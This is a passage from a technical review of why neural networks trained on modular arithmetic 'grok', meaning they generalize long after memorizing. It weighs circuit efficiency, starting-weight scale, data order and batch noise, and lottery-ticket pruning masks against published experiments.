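By the theorem, there is a constant $C$ such that, with fewer than $Cp^2$ training pairs, the expected squared error is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. The required share of the table therefore does not shrink as $p$ grows. Mohamadi and colleagues also proved that a wide enough network can fit its training data perfectly in this regime, so one would expect memorization without generalization early in training.

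Outside the kernel regime, networks that clearly separate right answers from wrong ones without any very large weight need fewer pairs, about $p^{5/3}$ ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about $p^{-1/3}$ of the table, a share that halves each time $p$ grows eightfold.

The theorem doesn't prove that training on 30% of the table must fail at p = 113, because it doesn't give the value of C. It also concerns squared error, and a network with a large squared error can still give the right answer the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a corresponding result holds for wrong answers.

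Their measurements support the account more directly. The kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically. Starting with small enough weights eliminated the gap between training and test accuracy, but both improved more slowly.

### Competition between circuits

Weight size and laziness explain why a network memorizes first. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why it would then change its method when its training accuracy is already perfect.

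Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network's scores for the right answers (its logits) grow, but larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. The penalty grows with the square of the norm, so a memorizing circuit that needs twice the generalizing circuit's norm to produce the same logits incurs four times the penalty. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

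A delay also requires the generalizing circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation that replaced real circuits with two fixed lookup tables. Grokking occurred when the generalizing table was more efficient but slower to learn. There was no delay when the speeds were equal, and test loss never fell when the generalizing table was less efficient.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. Each new example adds to what a memorizing circuit must store, while a general rule already covers it. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorization is more efficient. In experiments with transformers, the weight norm needed to memorize random labels grew with the dataset, while the norm needed for the general method stayed the same.

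The theory also predicted that a network that has grokked would go back to memorizing if training continued on few enough examples, an effect no one had reported. This "ungrokking" happened, and as predicted, it set in below a critical dataset size that did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Near that size, both circuits can survive. When Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, at least six ended with middling test accuracy.

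The theory relies on weight decay, so it does not cover networks that grok without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar regularizing effect.

Merrill and colleagues observed competition between groups of neurons in *A Tale of Two Circuits*. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on the parity of three inputs out of 40, using 1,000 training examples and five seeds. To find the neurons that controlled the output, they removed those with the smallest incoming weights as long as the predictions stayed the same. The number of neurons left fell by orders of magnitude as the network generalized, ending at six in three runs and eight in the other two. Eight neurons allow one for each setting of the three bits, and Merrill and colleagues also worked out a solution with six.

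This sparse subnetwork emerged in training. Merrill and colleagues identified its neurons at the end and traced their weights back through training. On average, these weights were about the same size as those of the other neurons until shortly before generalization, so starting size did not distinguish them. The neurons may have differed in another way, such as in which inputs their starting weights favoured, but Merrill and colleagues did not reset them to their starting weights and retrain them. Edelman and colleagues did so on a similar task and found that the starting weights of the surviving neurons mattered.

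### Changing the starting weights

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, varied the size of a network's starting weights by multiplying them all by a constant. The network had one hidden layer and was trained on 70% of the pairs for addition modulo 113, with results averaged over ten seeds. They counted a run as grokking if the gap between fitting the training data and generalizing was longer than the time it took to fit the training data. Networks grokked at multipliers of about 0.4 and above, so those with standard weights grokked and those with much smaller weights learned steadily. On a second task, classifying images of a simple magnet, the threshold was about 3, so networks with standard weights learned steadily.

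The networks learned the same kind of solution either way, with neurons that mostly used one frequency each. But those that learned steadily from small starting weights could often be pruned far more without losing accuracy. In the most extreme case, Manning-Coe and colleagues removed 95% of the weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. Starting scale can thus affect how sparse the final network is, so an experiment that changes scale may also change the subnetwork.

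Other properties of the starting distribution matter too. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports a much longer delay when the weights of the embedding layer, or of all the other layers, were drawn from a distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1 instead of one centred on zero. This shift also raises the typical size of the weights to 0.22, more than twice that of weights with the same spread around zero, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the mean from that of the size.

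Small starting weights do not always help. *Let Me Grok for You* reports that grokking persisted after careful tuning of the starting scale, and Truong and colleagues found that their networks did not grok faster when they started with small weights. The strength of weight decay may explain the disagreement. Truong and colleagues used a weight decay of 1, which soon brings the weight norm to the same level wherever it starts. Manning-Coe and colleagues used 0.00003, which lets the effect of the starting scale last much longer.

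The norm during training has a clearer effect. When Truong and colleagues held the norm constant after memorization, their networks generalized at every level they tried with p = 59, so there was no threshold that the norm had to cross. The time they needed grew exponentially with the norm:

$$T\propto e^{7.5\rho}$$

Here ρ is the held norm divided by the norm at which the network would normally generalize. Raising the norm by 10% roughly doubles the time. In a transformer the exponent was about 15, and the same increase multiplies the time by 4.5. The law does not hold for transformers with layer normalization, which rescales the activity inside the network so that the size of most weights does not affect the output.

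An exponential law is compatible with the earlier formula's logarithm, which applies when the norm is free to shrink. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) also derive a logarithmic delay for that case.

Howe adds evidence on how a large norm slows learning. When he forced ordinary training to follow the high norms of his runs with added structure, the networks' scores became so extreme that their confidence in their answers exceeded 99%. This left almost no gradient to learn from. The runs with added structure stayed at 60% to 70% confidence at similar norms.

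Howe's 8.6-fold median speed-up came from holding the norm at 45 in runs that also had the true groups. Two other ways of limiting the norm kept it at 56 and 57 but gave 6.6-fold and 2.8-fold speed-ups, so the level of the norm alone does not determine the timing. In a companion experiment, Howe grouped examples by magnitude into bands, which periodic features cannot express, and only one of 15 runs generalized. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026) reports a 17-fold speed-up from limiting the norm while using only the fact that the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

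### What a lottery account can keep

These results conflict with the claim that a network generalizes late only because it has not yet found the right connections. Changing the output scale alters the delay without changing any starting weight, and holding the weight norm higher lengthens it. A good subnetwork may still have to form before the network can generalize, while scale and weight decay determine how fast that happens. Minegishi and colleagues' matched-norm controls are consistent with this weaker claim.

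The claim that starting weights determine each neuron's frequency is easier to reconcile with the importance of scale. In He and colleagues' growth equations, the winning frequency depends on the relative starting sizes and phases of a neuron's waves. Multiplying all the starting magnitudes by s makes the competition run exactly s times as fast but doesn't change which frequency wins. The equations describe how long a frequency takes to pull ahead, which is not the same as the grokking delay.

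*Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (Truong, 2026) tested a similar division in partly trained transformers. Truong took pairs of runs that had not yet grokked, combined the direction of one run's weights (their relative values) with the norm of the other's, and continued training. In all 40 combinations, on modular addition and multiplication, the final frequencies were closer to those of the run that supplied the direction. A random direction at the same angle did not have this effect. Swapping the norm moved the delay only about 30% of the way toward the delay of the run that supplied the norm.

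The two roles were not fully separate, because networks with a larger norm switched to the other run's frequencies after a smaller change of direction. The experiment also provides little evidence about initialization, because earlier training had already shaped the directions.

Particular starting weights could still affect timing by determining which frequencies the network uses. Varma and colleagues saw large differences in efficiency between seeds and speculated that they arise because different initializations lead to different frequencies. When p is prime, no single frequency can be more efficient than another on the full table, because renaming each number a as ka turns a circuit for frequency 1 into one for frequency k with the same weights. Any difference would have to come from the number of frequencies, how well they combine, or which pairs are in the training set.

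Starting norm cannot explain why seeds differ under the same settings, so something of this kind is needed. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues used has about 226,000 randomly initialized weights, so their total norm varies by well under 1% from one seed to the next. Yet Howe's ten ordinary runs had a median generalization time of 19,950 epochs, while the fastest took 5,500. Liu and colleagues also noticed that some seeds were consistently slower across different strengths of weight decay.

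## The view that data order and training noise decide the outcome

Two runs with the same settings can also differ because of randomness during training. Most networks train on small batches of examples in random order. The gradient for one batch differs a little from the gradient for the whole training set, so every step contains some noise. On this view, that noise determines when a network generalizes or which solution it reaches, and the starting weights matter less.

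### A random walk among solutions

Millidge (2022) proposed an early version of this idea in the blog post *Grokking Grokking*. It concerns the set of all weight values that fit the training data perfectly. This set is empty if the network has too few weights. With more weights, it consists of isolated islands, and with enough weights the islands merge into one connected surface.

Training first brings the network to a more or less random point on this surface, where it has probably only memorized its examples. The gradient of the full training loss is zero there, so only batch noise moves the weights, and they drift along the surface. Much later they may reach a region where the network generalizes. A network with too few weights for a connected surface would stay on the first disconnected piece it reached and never grok.

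Millidge treats weight decay as a preference for small weights. If the solutions that generalize have small weights, this preference shrinks the area the walk has to cover. Kozyrev's *How to explain grokking* (2024) also models grokking as Brownian motion, the random jostling of a particle in a fluid.

A walk with no preferred direction should leave the generalizing region as easily as it enters, yet networks that have grokked rarely stop generalizing. Millidge offers two explanations in *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023). The first is that noise pushes the weights off the surface of solutions that fit the training data, and later steps pull them back. Where the loss curves steeply, this moves the weights further along the surface, so they tend to leave steep regions and settle in flat ones. The second is that flat regions may take up far more of the surface, so even an undirected walk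 would spend most of its time there. Both explanations assume that flatter solutions generalize better. Millidge presented the original random-walk idea as speculation and did not test it.

### Steady progress or a lucky find

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum compared the random walk with a lottery-ticket explanation, in which weak versions of the generalizing method's parts are present at the start and training gradually strengthens them. If the weights instead wander until they happen to find a good region, those parts should show no steady trend during the long plateau before test accuracy rises. Under the lottery-ticket explanation, they should grow throughout the plateau.

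Nanda and Lieberum tested this with excluded loss, which is the training loss recalculated after removing one of the frequencies the network ends up using from its outputs. The removal hardly affects a network that has only memorized the training data, but it raises the loss of one that already relies on that frequency. Excluded loss rose smoothly from about epoch 1,000, and by epoch 7,000 a few frequencies already stood out in the embedding. Test accuracy did not rise until about epoch 9,000.

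They concluded that grokking is not a random walk. The measurements rule out a walk with no direction, but not the drift toward flat regions that Millidge later proposed, which could also produce gradual progress. A stronger objection to both versions is that these networks grokked without any batch noise, because they used the whole training set at every step. So these runs also don't show how much batch noise contributes when it is present.

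When Daniel Kokotajlo asked in the comments how the two explanations differ, Nanda agreed that they are hard to tell apart. A winning ticket present at initialization looks much like one the network finds by chance in its first 200 steps.

The evidence Nanda liked best came from Eric Michaud. In the trained embedding, the numbers form a circle along the two main directions. When Michaud plotted the untrained embedding along the same directions, the result was already "pretty circle-y". This suggests that training strengthened a pattern that the starting weights partly contained, but it does not show that the winning frequency started ahead of the others. The embedding places 113 numbers in a space of 128 dimensions, so a random embedding contains a perfect circle for every frequency along some pair of directions.

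Later theories also use Millidge's surface of solutions, but without the noise. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Muşat, 2025) proves that, in the limit of very small learning rates and weight decay, gradient descent after memorization reduces the weight norm while staying on the surface of zero loss. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir) describes the same two phases for a wide range of losses. The network first fits its data almost as if there were no weight decay. After a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, it begins to drift slowly toward smaller weights.

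Nanda and Lieberum's results roughly fit that timescale. When they reduced weight decay from 1 to 0.01, grokking took 60 times as long, compared with the 100 times expected if the delay were proportional to 1/λ. In this noiseless limit, the starting weights and the training data determine the whole path. Initialization could therefore decide the outcome of the drift that produces grokking, and noise matters only if it can push the network onto a different path.

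### Why the order of batches matters

Training on batch A and then batch B gives different weights from training on B and then A. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the losses on the two batches, η the learning rate, and $H_B$ the Hessian of $L_B$, a table that describes how its gradient changes as the weights move. After a step on A, the gradient on B is approximately

$$\nabla L_B\big(\theta-\eta\nabla L_A(\theta)\big)\approx\nabla L_B(\theta)-\eta\,H_B(\theta)\,\nabla L_A(\theta)$$

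The last term depends on which batch comes first. Training on A then B, rather than B then A, changes the weights by $\eta^2(H_B\nabla L_A-H_A\nabla L_B)$.

Suppose a network has a single weight that starts at 0. Batch A has the loss $(\theta-1)^2/2$, which pulls the weight toward 1, and batch B has the loss $3(\theta+1)^2/2$, which pulls it more strongly toward −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, A followed by B moves the weight to 0.1 and then −0.23. B followed by A moves it to −0.3 and then −0.17. The first order's final weight minus the second's is −0.06, as the formula predicts.

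One swap has little effect, but the effects can add up over many epochs. If the order changes at random every epoch, the differences point in unrelated directions and their sum grows roughly as the square root of the number of epochs, so after 500 epochs it would be about 22 times a single epoch's effect. If the order stays the same and the differences keep pointing the same way, their sum grows in proportion to the number of epochs and would be 500 times a single epoch's effect.

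### Four orders of the same examples

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, tested how strong the effect of data order can be on addition modulo 9,973. LeDoux trained two-layer transformers on 300,000 pairs, or 0.3% of all possible pairs, and tested them on a million others. Training used batches of 256 examples and a weight decay of 0.1. In the main comparison, four networks had the same starting weights and training pairs and differed only in the order of the examples.

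| Order of the examples (a, b) | Test accuracy in the main run | Seeds that generalized |
|---|---|---|
| Strided: sorted by the remainder of a after division by 99, then by a | 99.5% at epoch 487 | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed shuffle: one random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% at epoch 659 | 6 of 6 |
| Fresh shuffle: a new random order every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs | 0 of 1 |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs | 0 of 1 |

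Chance accuracy is 0.01%. The network with fresh shuffles memorized its whole training set, while the one with examples sorted by answer did not learn the training pairs. So repeating an order is not enough by itself. When the examples are sorted by answer, each batch covers only eight or nine neighbouring answers, and the next batch covers different ones, so the updates keep counteracting each other.

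Order also influenced which solution the network learned. With the strided order, frequency 101 was the strongest in the embedding by epoch 3, followed later by 202, 404, 808 and further doublings. Frequency 101 was the strongest in all six seeds, although each seed had different starting weights and a different set of 300,000 pairs. This includes the seed that failed to generalize, which stalled at 20% to 25% test accuracy.

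The number 101 comes from the sorting rule, since 9,973 divided by 99 is about 100.7. In the strided order, a usually increases by 99 from one value to the next. At frequency 101, a step of 99 is almost exactly one full turn, because 99 × 101 is 9,999, which is 26 more than 9,973. All the values of a in a batch therefore sit at nearly the same angle on that circle.

The experiment is hard to interpret because sorting changes which examples share a batch as well as the order in which the batches arrive. LeDoux acknowledges this and treats the two changes as one, but the Hessian term describes only the interaction between successive batches. Part of the preference for frequency 101 could therefore come from the unusual contents of each batch. A cleaner test would keep the strided batches intact and shuffle their order every epoch.

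With the fixed shuffle, the strongest frequency was instead 2,205 by epoch 7, but 3,234 had overtaken it by the end. LeDoux attributes both frequencies to accidental patterns in that shuffle. But LeDoux measured frequencies for the fixed shuffle with only one seed, which also set the starting weights. The starting weights could therefore have favoured 2,205, and the strided order could have been strong enough to override their effect. Repeating the same shuffle with new starting weights would distinguish the two explanations.

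### From engineered orders to ordinary shuffling

The strided result shows that data order can override initialization in determining which frequency a network learns, but not that it usually does. The strided order pushes the network toward one frequency in every epoch, while ordinary shuffling does not consistently favor any frequency. LeDoux suggests that some of the variation researchers attribute to initialization comes from accidental ordering effects that fail to cancel. Testing that would require several runs with the same starting weights and training pairs but different sequences of fresh shuffles. LeDoux ran fresh shuffles at p = 9,973 only once, and that network never generalized, so it has no final frequencies to compare.

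LeDoux also measured how much of the gradient depends on data order, by running three extra shuffled epochs from the same weights and separating the part of the gradient they shared from the rest. The order-dependent part made up 83% to 89% of the gradient in all four conditions. It was about as large in networks that failed as in those that succeeded, so its size alone does not show whether order affected the outcome.

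The contrast is much smaller when there is enough data for ordinary training to work. LeDoux trained one-layer networks on 2,500 pairs, or about 27% of the table, for addition modulo 97. Every order in the comparison led to generalization. These are the average epochs to finish over five seeds:

| Weight decay | Strided | Fixed shuffle | Fresh shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 230 | 253 |
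| 0.05 | 390 | 381 | 437 |
| 0.01 | 1,375 | 1,206 | 1,776 |

A fixed shuffle shortened training by 9% at the strongest weight decay and by 32% at the weakest. Reducing weight decay from 0.1 to 0.01 had a far larger effect, since training with fresh shuffles then took seven times as long. Most grokking experiments use a comparable share of the table, so these figures are a better guide to them than the results at p = 9,973.

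LeDoux argues that random ordering entirely explains the delay in the large experiment and that the strided order removes it. By the usual measure, some delay remained. The strided network reached 90% training accuracy at about epoch 140, when its test accuracy was still below 5%, and did not reach 99.5% test accuracy until epoch 487. But LeDoux interprets this gap as a period when the network had the right kind of solution but too few frequencies to distinguish neighbouring answers.

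The failure with fresh shuffles also depends on the settings. LeDoux tried only one seed and one strength of weight decay at p = 9,973. The learning rate fell almost to zero by epoch 5,000, which left little chance of late generalization. Mohamadi and colleagues' $p^{5/3}$ result suggests that roughly 4.6 million training pairs are sufficient. LeDoux's training set was smaller, but it may still have been large enough, because the result doesn't give the minimum number needed.

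LeDoux accepts that networks also grok in full-batch training and limits the claim to mini-batch training. In full-batch training, the Hessian term involves only the whole dataset's gradient, so shuffling cannot make it vary between runs. The term therefore does not explain why Nanda and colleagues' five full-batch runs learned different frequencies.

### Copying a run partway through

A more direct test of the effect of ordinary noise is to copy a network during training and then train the copies with different noise. Frankle and colleagues developed this test for networks that classify images.

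1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies of it.
2. Finish training both copies, each with its own random data order and its own random alterations to the images.
3. Mix the final weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ in different proportions and measure the error $\mathcal{E}$ of each mixture.

The error barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two finished networks:

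$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\mathcal{E}\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{E}(W_1)+\mathcal{E}(W_2)\big)$$

If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, meaning that they lie in the same low-error region and error barely rises along the straight line between them. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable when the barrier was below 2 percentage points. They averaged over three initializations with three runs each.

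| Network | Image collection | Stable from |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | initialization |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | step 1,000, or 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000, or 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (large photographs) | epoch 28, or 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18, or 20% |

When Frankle and colleagues copied any network except LeNet at initialization, the error of the mixtures rose to the level of random guessing. The weights a short way into training determined which region those networks would reach, but the starting weights did not. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues also retrained late copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for the full number of steps and found the same barriers.

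*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the test with a deeper network, ResNet-110, on photographs from 100 classes and found the same result. The copies were trained on the data in the same order until epoch k and in different orders afterwards. The loss between them fell as k increased, and they became connected while k was still small compared with the length of training.

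These results do not predict when a grokking network becomes stable. The small transformers in grokking experiments are about the same size as both LeNet (266,000 weights), which is stable from the start, and ResNet-20 (274,000 weights), which is not. Grokking runs also continue for thousands of steps after the training loss is nearly zero, which gives noise more time to affect the outcome.

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies a related test to grokking. It creates branches from one run by briefly changing the weight decay, then compares each branch with the original when both first reach 95% test accuracy, measuring the test loss at 51 points on the line between them. This tests whether a change in regularization sends the network to a different region, not whether a new batch order does.

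*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), which studies modular arithmetic, distinguishes copies of one run from networks trained independently. Two networks can use the same method even if there is a barrier between them, meaning that loss rises along the straight line between their weights. This is because reordering a network's hidden neurons can change its weights greatly without changing what it computes. Independently trained networks therefore often need their neurons matched up before the loss along that line is informative.

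Copies of a network are simpler to compare on modular addition, because researchers can check whether they learned the same frequencies. Nanda pointed out in the discussion of the 2022 post that reordering neurons cannot turn a solution at one frequency into a solution at another. LeDoux's main runs are close to a test of copies made at step zero, since they shared starting weights and training pairs. In those runs, the strided order and the fixed shuffle led to different frequencies within the first seven epochs. With ordinary shuffles, the most useful test would be to copy a network at initialization, just after memorization and midway through the plateau, then compare the copies' frequencies and generalization times.

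Batch noise does not always cause large differences in timing. It did not in Barak and colleagues' sparse parity runs, though those networks had no grokking delay.

### Slingshots

Disturbances can also arise from training itself. Thilak and colleagues (2022) linked grokking to slingshots, which are sudden spikes in training loss. They proposed that the spikes push the weights into a new region and act as regularization, so a network can grok without weight decay.

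Nanda and Lieberum found that their networks could grok without slingshots, and traced the spikes in their runs to rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest nonzero loss they could compute for one example was about 0.00000012. Once the network had memorized an example well enough, that example's loss and gradient both rounded to zero, as if it had been removed from the training set. Training could then push the network's answer for that example in the wrong direction. The optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average of past gradients, which sustained the push long enough to cause a spike.

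Calculating the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the slingshots from full-batch training. With small batches, some rarer and milder spikes remained, so rounding was not the only cause. Nanda and Lieberum's networks had weight decay to drive generalization, so it remains open whether slingshots help networks that train without it.

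## Does a pruning mask show what was present at initialization?

A grokked ticket combines the network's initial weights with a pruning mask taken after generalization. If the ticket learns quickly, either part could be responsible. Masks taken before generalization did not work with the same initial weights, so the mask matters. That comparison does not show whether other initial weights would have worked just as well.

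A pruning mask can hold enough information to encode every answer to the task. The network that Minegishi and colleagues trained on addition modulo 67 has 33,500 embedding weights and 24,000 weights leading into its hidden layer. Recording which 40% of these weights a mask keeps takes about 56,000 bits, while writing out the complete addition table takes only about 27,000. The mask probably contains far less information than the 56,000-bit maximum.

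### New weights under the same mask

In Frankle and Carbin's tests on handwritten digits, pruned networks that started from their original initial weights matched the full network's accuracy until only 2.9% of the weights were left. Pruned networks with the same masks but new random initial weights fell below it once 21% were left.

This shows that the original weights suit the mask better than new ones do, but not that they were unusually good. The mask depends on how those particular weights developed in training, so it would suit other weights less well even if the original ones were ordinary. Frankle and Carbin also found that the tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so the tickets did not start close to a finished solution.

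*One ticket to win them all* (2019) points out that the redrawn tickets also have an advantage, because they keep a mask that only training the original network could produce. The paper therefore adds two weaker controls, one with the mask shuffled within each layer and one with it shuffled across the whole network. On small photographs, the winning ticket beat all three kinds of random ticket.

In larger networks, the original weights can lose their advantage. In their work on stability, Frankle and colleagues rewound tickets all the way to initialization and measured these test accuracies, in percent:

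| Network | Full network | Ticket with original weights | Same mask, new weights | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| VGG-16, low learning rate | 91.7 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| VGG-16, standard learning rate | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 |

At the standard learning rate, the pruned VGG-16 did as well with new starting weights as with its original ones. At a tenth of that rate, it did 1.4 percentage points better with the original weights and almost matched the full network. Whether the original weights seem special therefore depends partly on the learning rate.

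Rewinding to an early training step instead of step zero restores full accuracy in the larger networks. But a ticket rewound to step 2,000 is evidence about the weights at step 2,000, after training has changed them. Grokked tickets work from step zero, so this problem does not affect them. However, Minegishi and colleagues did not redraw the weights under a grokked mask, so their results do not show whether the original weights were needed.

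### Masks as a form of training

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, tested which properties of the starting weights a ticket needs. In small image networks, they replaced the kept weights with new random values, the old values in shuffled order, or a constant of fixed size for each layer. All three replacements did worse than the original weights when the signs were random. Keeping each weight's original sign improved all three, and constants with the original signs worked as well as the original weights.

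So the sign of each weight mattered far more than its size. This is compatible with the view that starting weights favour particular frequencies. For weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, the correlation between a weight and its sign is about 0.80. The same correlation holds for each wave in a neuron's list of starting weights, so replacing the weights with their signs preserves most of the original frequency pattern.

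Signs may matter less under other training methods. *Masks, Signs, and Learning Rate Rewinding* examines learning rate rewinding, which keeps the trained weights after pruning and restarts only the learning rate schedule. This method can flip signs early in training, which seems to help it train networks with many different masks, including random ones.

Zhou and colleagues also asked why setting the removed weights to zero helps. Suppose one weight shrinks from 0.30 to 0.02 during training while another grows from 0.10 to 0.50. Magnitude pruning sets the first to zero, close to its trained value, so the ticket keeps most of that weight's training. Rewinding returns the second to 0.10, which undoes its training.

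To test this explanation, Zhou and colleagues froze the removed weights at their initial values instead of zero, and the tickets generally did worse. They then set a removed weight to zero only if it had moved toward zero in training, and otherwise left it at its initial value. These tickets matched the ordinary ones at low pruning rates and beat them at high rates. They concluded that masking is a kind of training.

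A mask can make an untrained network accurate. Zhou and colleagues kept only the weights that were large after training and had not changed sign. With those weights returned to their random starting values, the network classified about 80% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance. They then trained masks directly, over random weights reduced to signed constants and rescaled to make up for the missing connections. The best mask reached 98.0% on digits, slightly above the 97.7% of a network with trained weights. On small photographs, their deepest network reached 76.5% with a learned mask and 78.3% with trained weights.

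The weights in these networks were never trained, so the information about the task came from choosing the mask. High accuracy after pruning is therefore weak evidence that the full network had a working solution before training.

### Shuffling the mask

Another way to test what a mask contains is to shuffle it within each layer, which keeps the number of connections but destroys their pattern. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* with four methods that choose a mask before training, including SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow. Shuffling never reduced accuracy on their image tasks, and redrawing the weights made no difference either. The only useful information in these masks was how many weights to keep in each layer.

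By contrast, when Frankle and colleagues pruned a network by magnitude after training, shuffling the mask or redrawing the weights lowered its accuracy.

They also compared two kinds of mask on weights from early in training. One came from the end of the run, and the other used only the sizes of the weights at the time of pruning. On ResNet-20, the final mask applied to weights from step 1,000 gave an accuracy that masks based on current sizes did not reach until step 25,000. The sizes of the early weights therefore did not reveal most of what made the final mask useful.

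*Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that even masks from trained networks can fail the shuffling test if the weights are reset to their initial values. In one test, the researchers chose masks using training images with scrambled labels and pixels, then trained the tickets on the real images. These tickets did as well as ordinary ones, and shuffling their masks within layers did not hurt performance either.

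Su and colleagues then skipped the first training run and drew random masks that kept fewer weights in deeper layers. With 95% of the weights removed from ResNet-32, these random tickets reached 91.6% accuracy on small photographs, compared with 91.4% for lottery tickets and 94.6% for the full network. When they kept the trained weights instead of rewinding them, accuracy was 93.0%, and it dropped to 91.3% when they shuffled those weights within layers.

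These results conflict with the successful tickets on handwritten digits, but they come from larger networks trained at a learning rate of 0.1, the same rate as in the VGG-16 runs where original weights had no advantage. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) also suggests that shuffling the mask can hurt performance. Its newer method of searching for masks found tickets that did better on ResNet-20 than versions with shuffled masks or redrawn weights, especially when few weights remained.

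The shuffling test would also be useful for grokked tickets, because Minegishi and colleagues compared their ticket with randomly pruned networks at the same overall pruning rate but do not report matching the rate in each layer. Their grokked masks have periodic patterns, so shuffling would probably slow the tickets down. If shuffling didn't slow them down, the number of connections in each layer would explain the speed-up better than a particular subnetwork.

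### Moving a mask to another initialization

A mask may fail on new starting weights only because the neurons are in a different order. If run A uses neuron 3 for a job that neuron 40 does in run B, A's mask will keep the wrong connections in B.

Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for this in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*. They trained networks A and B, pruned A to get a mask, and matched each of A's neurons with the neuron in B that responded most similarly to the training images. They then rearranged the mask to follow this matching and used it to train B again from an earlier point in its training.

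These are the test accuracies, in percent, for a ResNet-20 at 16 times its usual width, with 97% of its weights removed, on photographs from 100 classes:

| Weights rewound to | A's mask, A's weights | A's mask rearranged, B's weights | A's mask as it was, B's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 77.5 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| Epoch 10 | 81.1 | 79.1 | 76.7 |
| Epoch 100 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 75.5 |

With weights from epoch 100, rearranging the mask recovered 73% of the accuracy lost by moving it to B. In a network of the usual width, where neurons are harder to match, rearranging it recovered 35%. Part of a mask's apparent dependence on its original weights can therefore come from the arbitrary order of the neurons.

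At initialization, the choice of mask and weights made a difference of only about one percentage point. The gap widened by epoch 10, so most of the match between mask and weights in these networks seems to arise early in training. The matching method required training both A and B to the end, so the rearranged mask also contains information from B's later training.

A single initialization can also produce many different winning tickets. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) reports that when training, pruning and rewinding were repeated five times from each initialization, the masks overlapped barely more than chance would predict. This shows that the starting weights did not determine a single mask. It does not prove that the solutions differed, because different neurons can play the same role in different runs.

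### What the existence theorems prove

Some mathematical results guarantee that good subnetworks exist without any training. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach et al., 2020) shows that a random network that is wide enough and twice as deep as a target network will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork that approximates the target to within a chosen error. Pruning only removes connections, so the remaining weights keep their random values.

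The idea is to build each weight of the target from random parts. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by a weight w. In the random network, x can reach the output through many hidden ReLU neurons. If a neuron has a positive input weight u and an output weight v, then for positive x it contributes

$$v\,\max(0,ux)=uv\,x$$

With enough neurons, some product uv will be close to w, and the mask keeps that path and removes the others. Neurons with negative input weights handle negative x in the same way. Repeating this for every weight reproduces the target approximately. The construction uses two random layers for each target layer, so the random network must be deeper.

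Finding one random number close enough to each weight takes many candidates. Suppose the target value is 0.37, the tolerance is 0.01, and the candidates are uniform between −1 and 1. Each has a 1% chance of being close enough, so 99% confidence takes about 460 of them. Pensia and colleagues (2020) greatly reduced the required network width by letting several random values add up to the target. Twenty candidates have 1,048,576 subsets, of which about 4,500 on average sum to within 0.01 of 0.37. With this method, the number of candidates needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

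The same arithmetic suggests that a network usually contains many suitable subnetworks. Experiments in *Randomly Initialized Subnetworks with Iterative Weight Recycling* (2023) support this. Searches that used the same random weights and the same sequence of training data, but different initial scores for choosing the mask, produced clearly different masks that worked well.

The theorems apply whether or not the target network is useful. For addition modulo 113, with 30% of the pairs used for training, the number of ways to fill in the rest of the table has more than 18,000 digits, and only one of those ways is correct. A small network that memorizes the training pairs and gives wrong answers elsewhere is as valid a target as one that adds on a circle. If the random network is wide enough for targets of both sizes, it very probably contains approximations to both.

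The existence of a suitable subnetwork therefore cannot by itself explain why training reaches a generalizing solution, or why it reaches a memorizing one first. It also cannot explain differences between seeds, because the theorems apply to nearly every random draw. A lottery explanation also needs a reason why gradient descent would strengthen one subnetwork before another. Circuit efficiency and the growth rates of competing frequencies are two possible reasons.

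The widths in the theorems may also exceed those of real grokking networks. Edge-popup failed on the random weights of Minegishi and colleagues' narrower networks, but it may have missed a subnetwork that existed, or there may have been none.

### What a periodic mask leaves out

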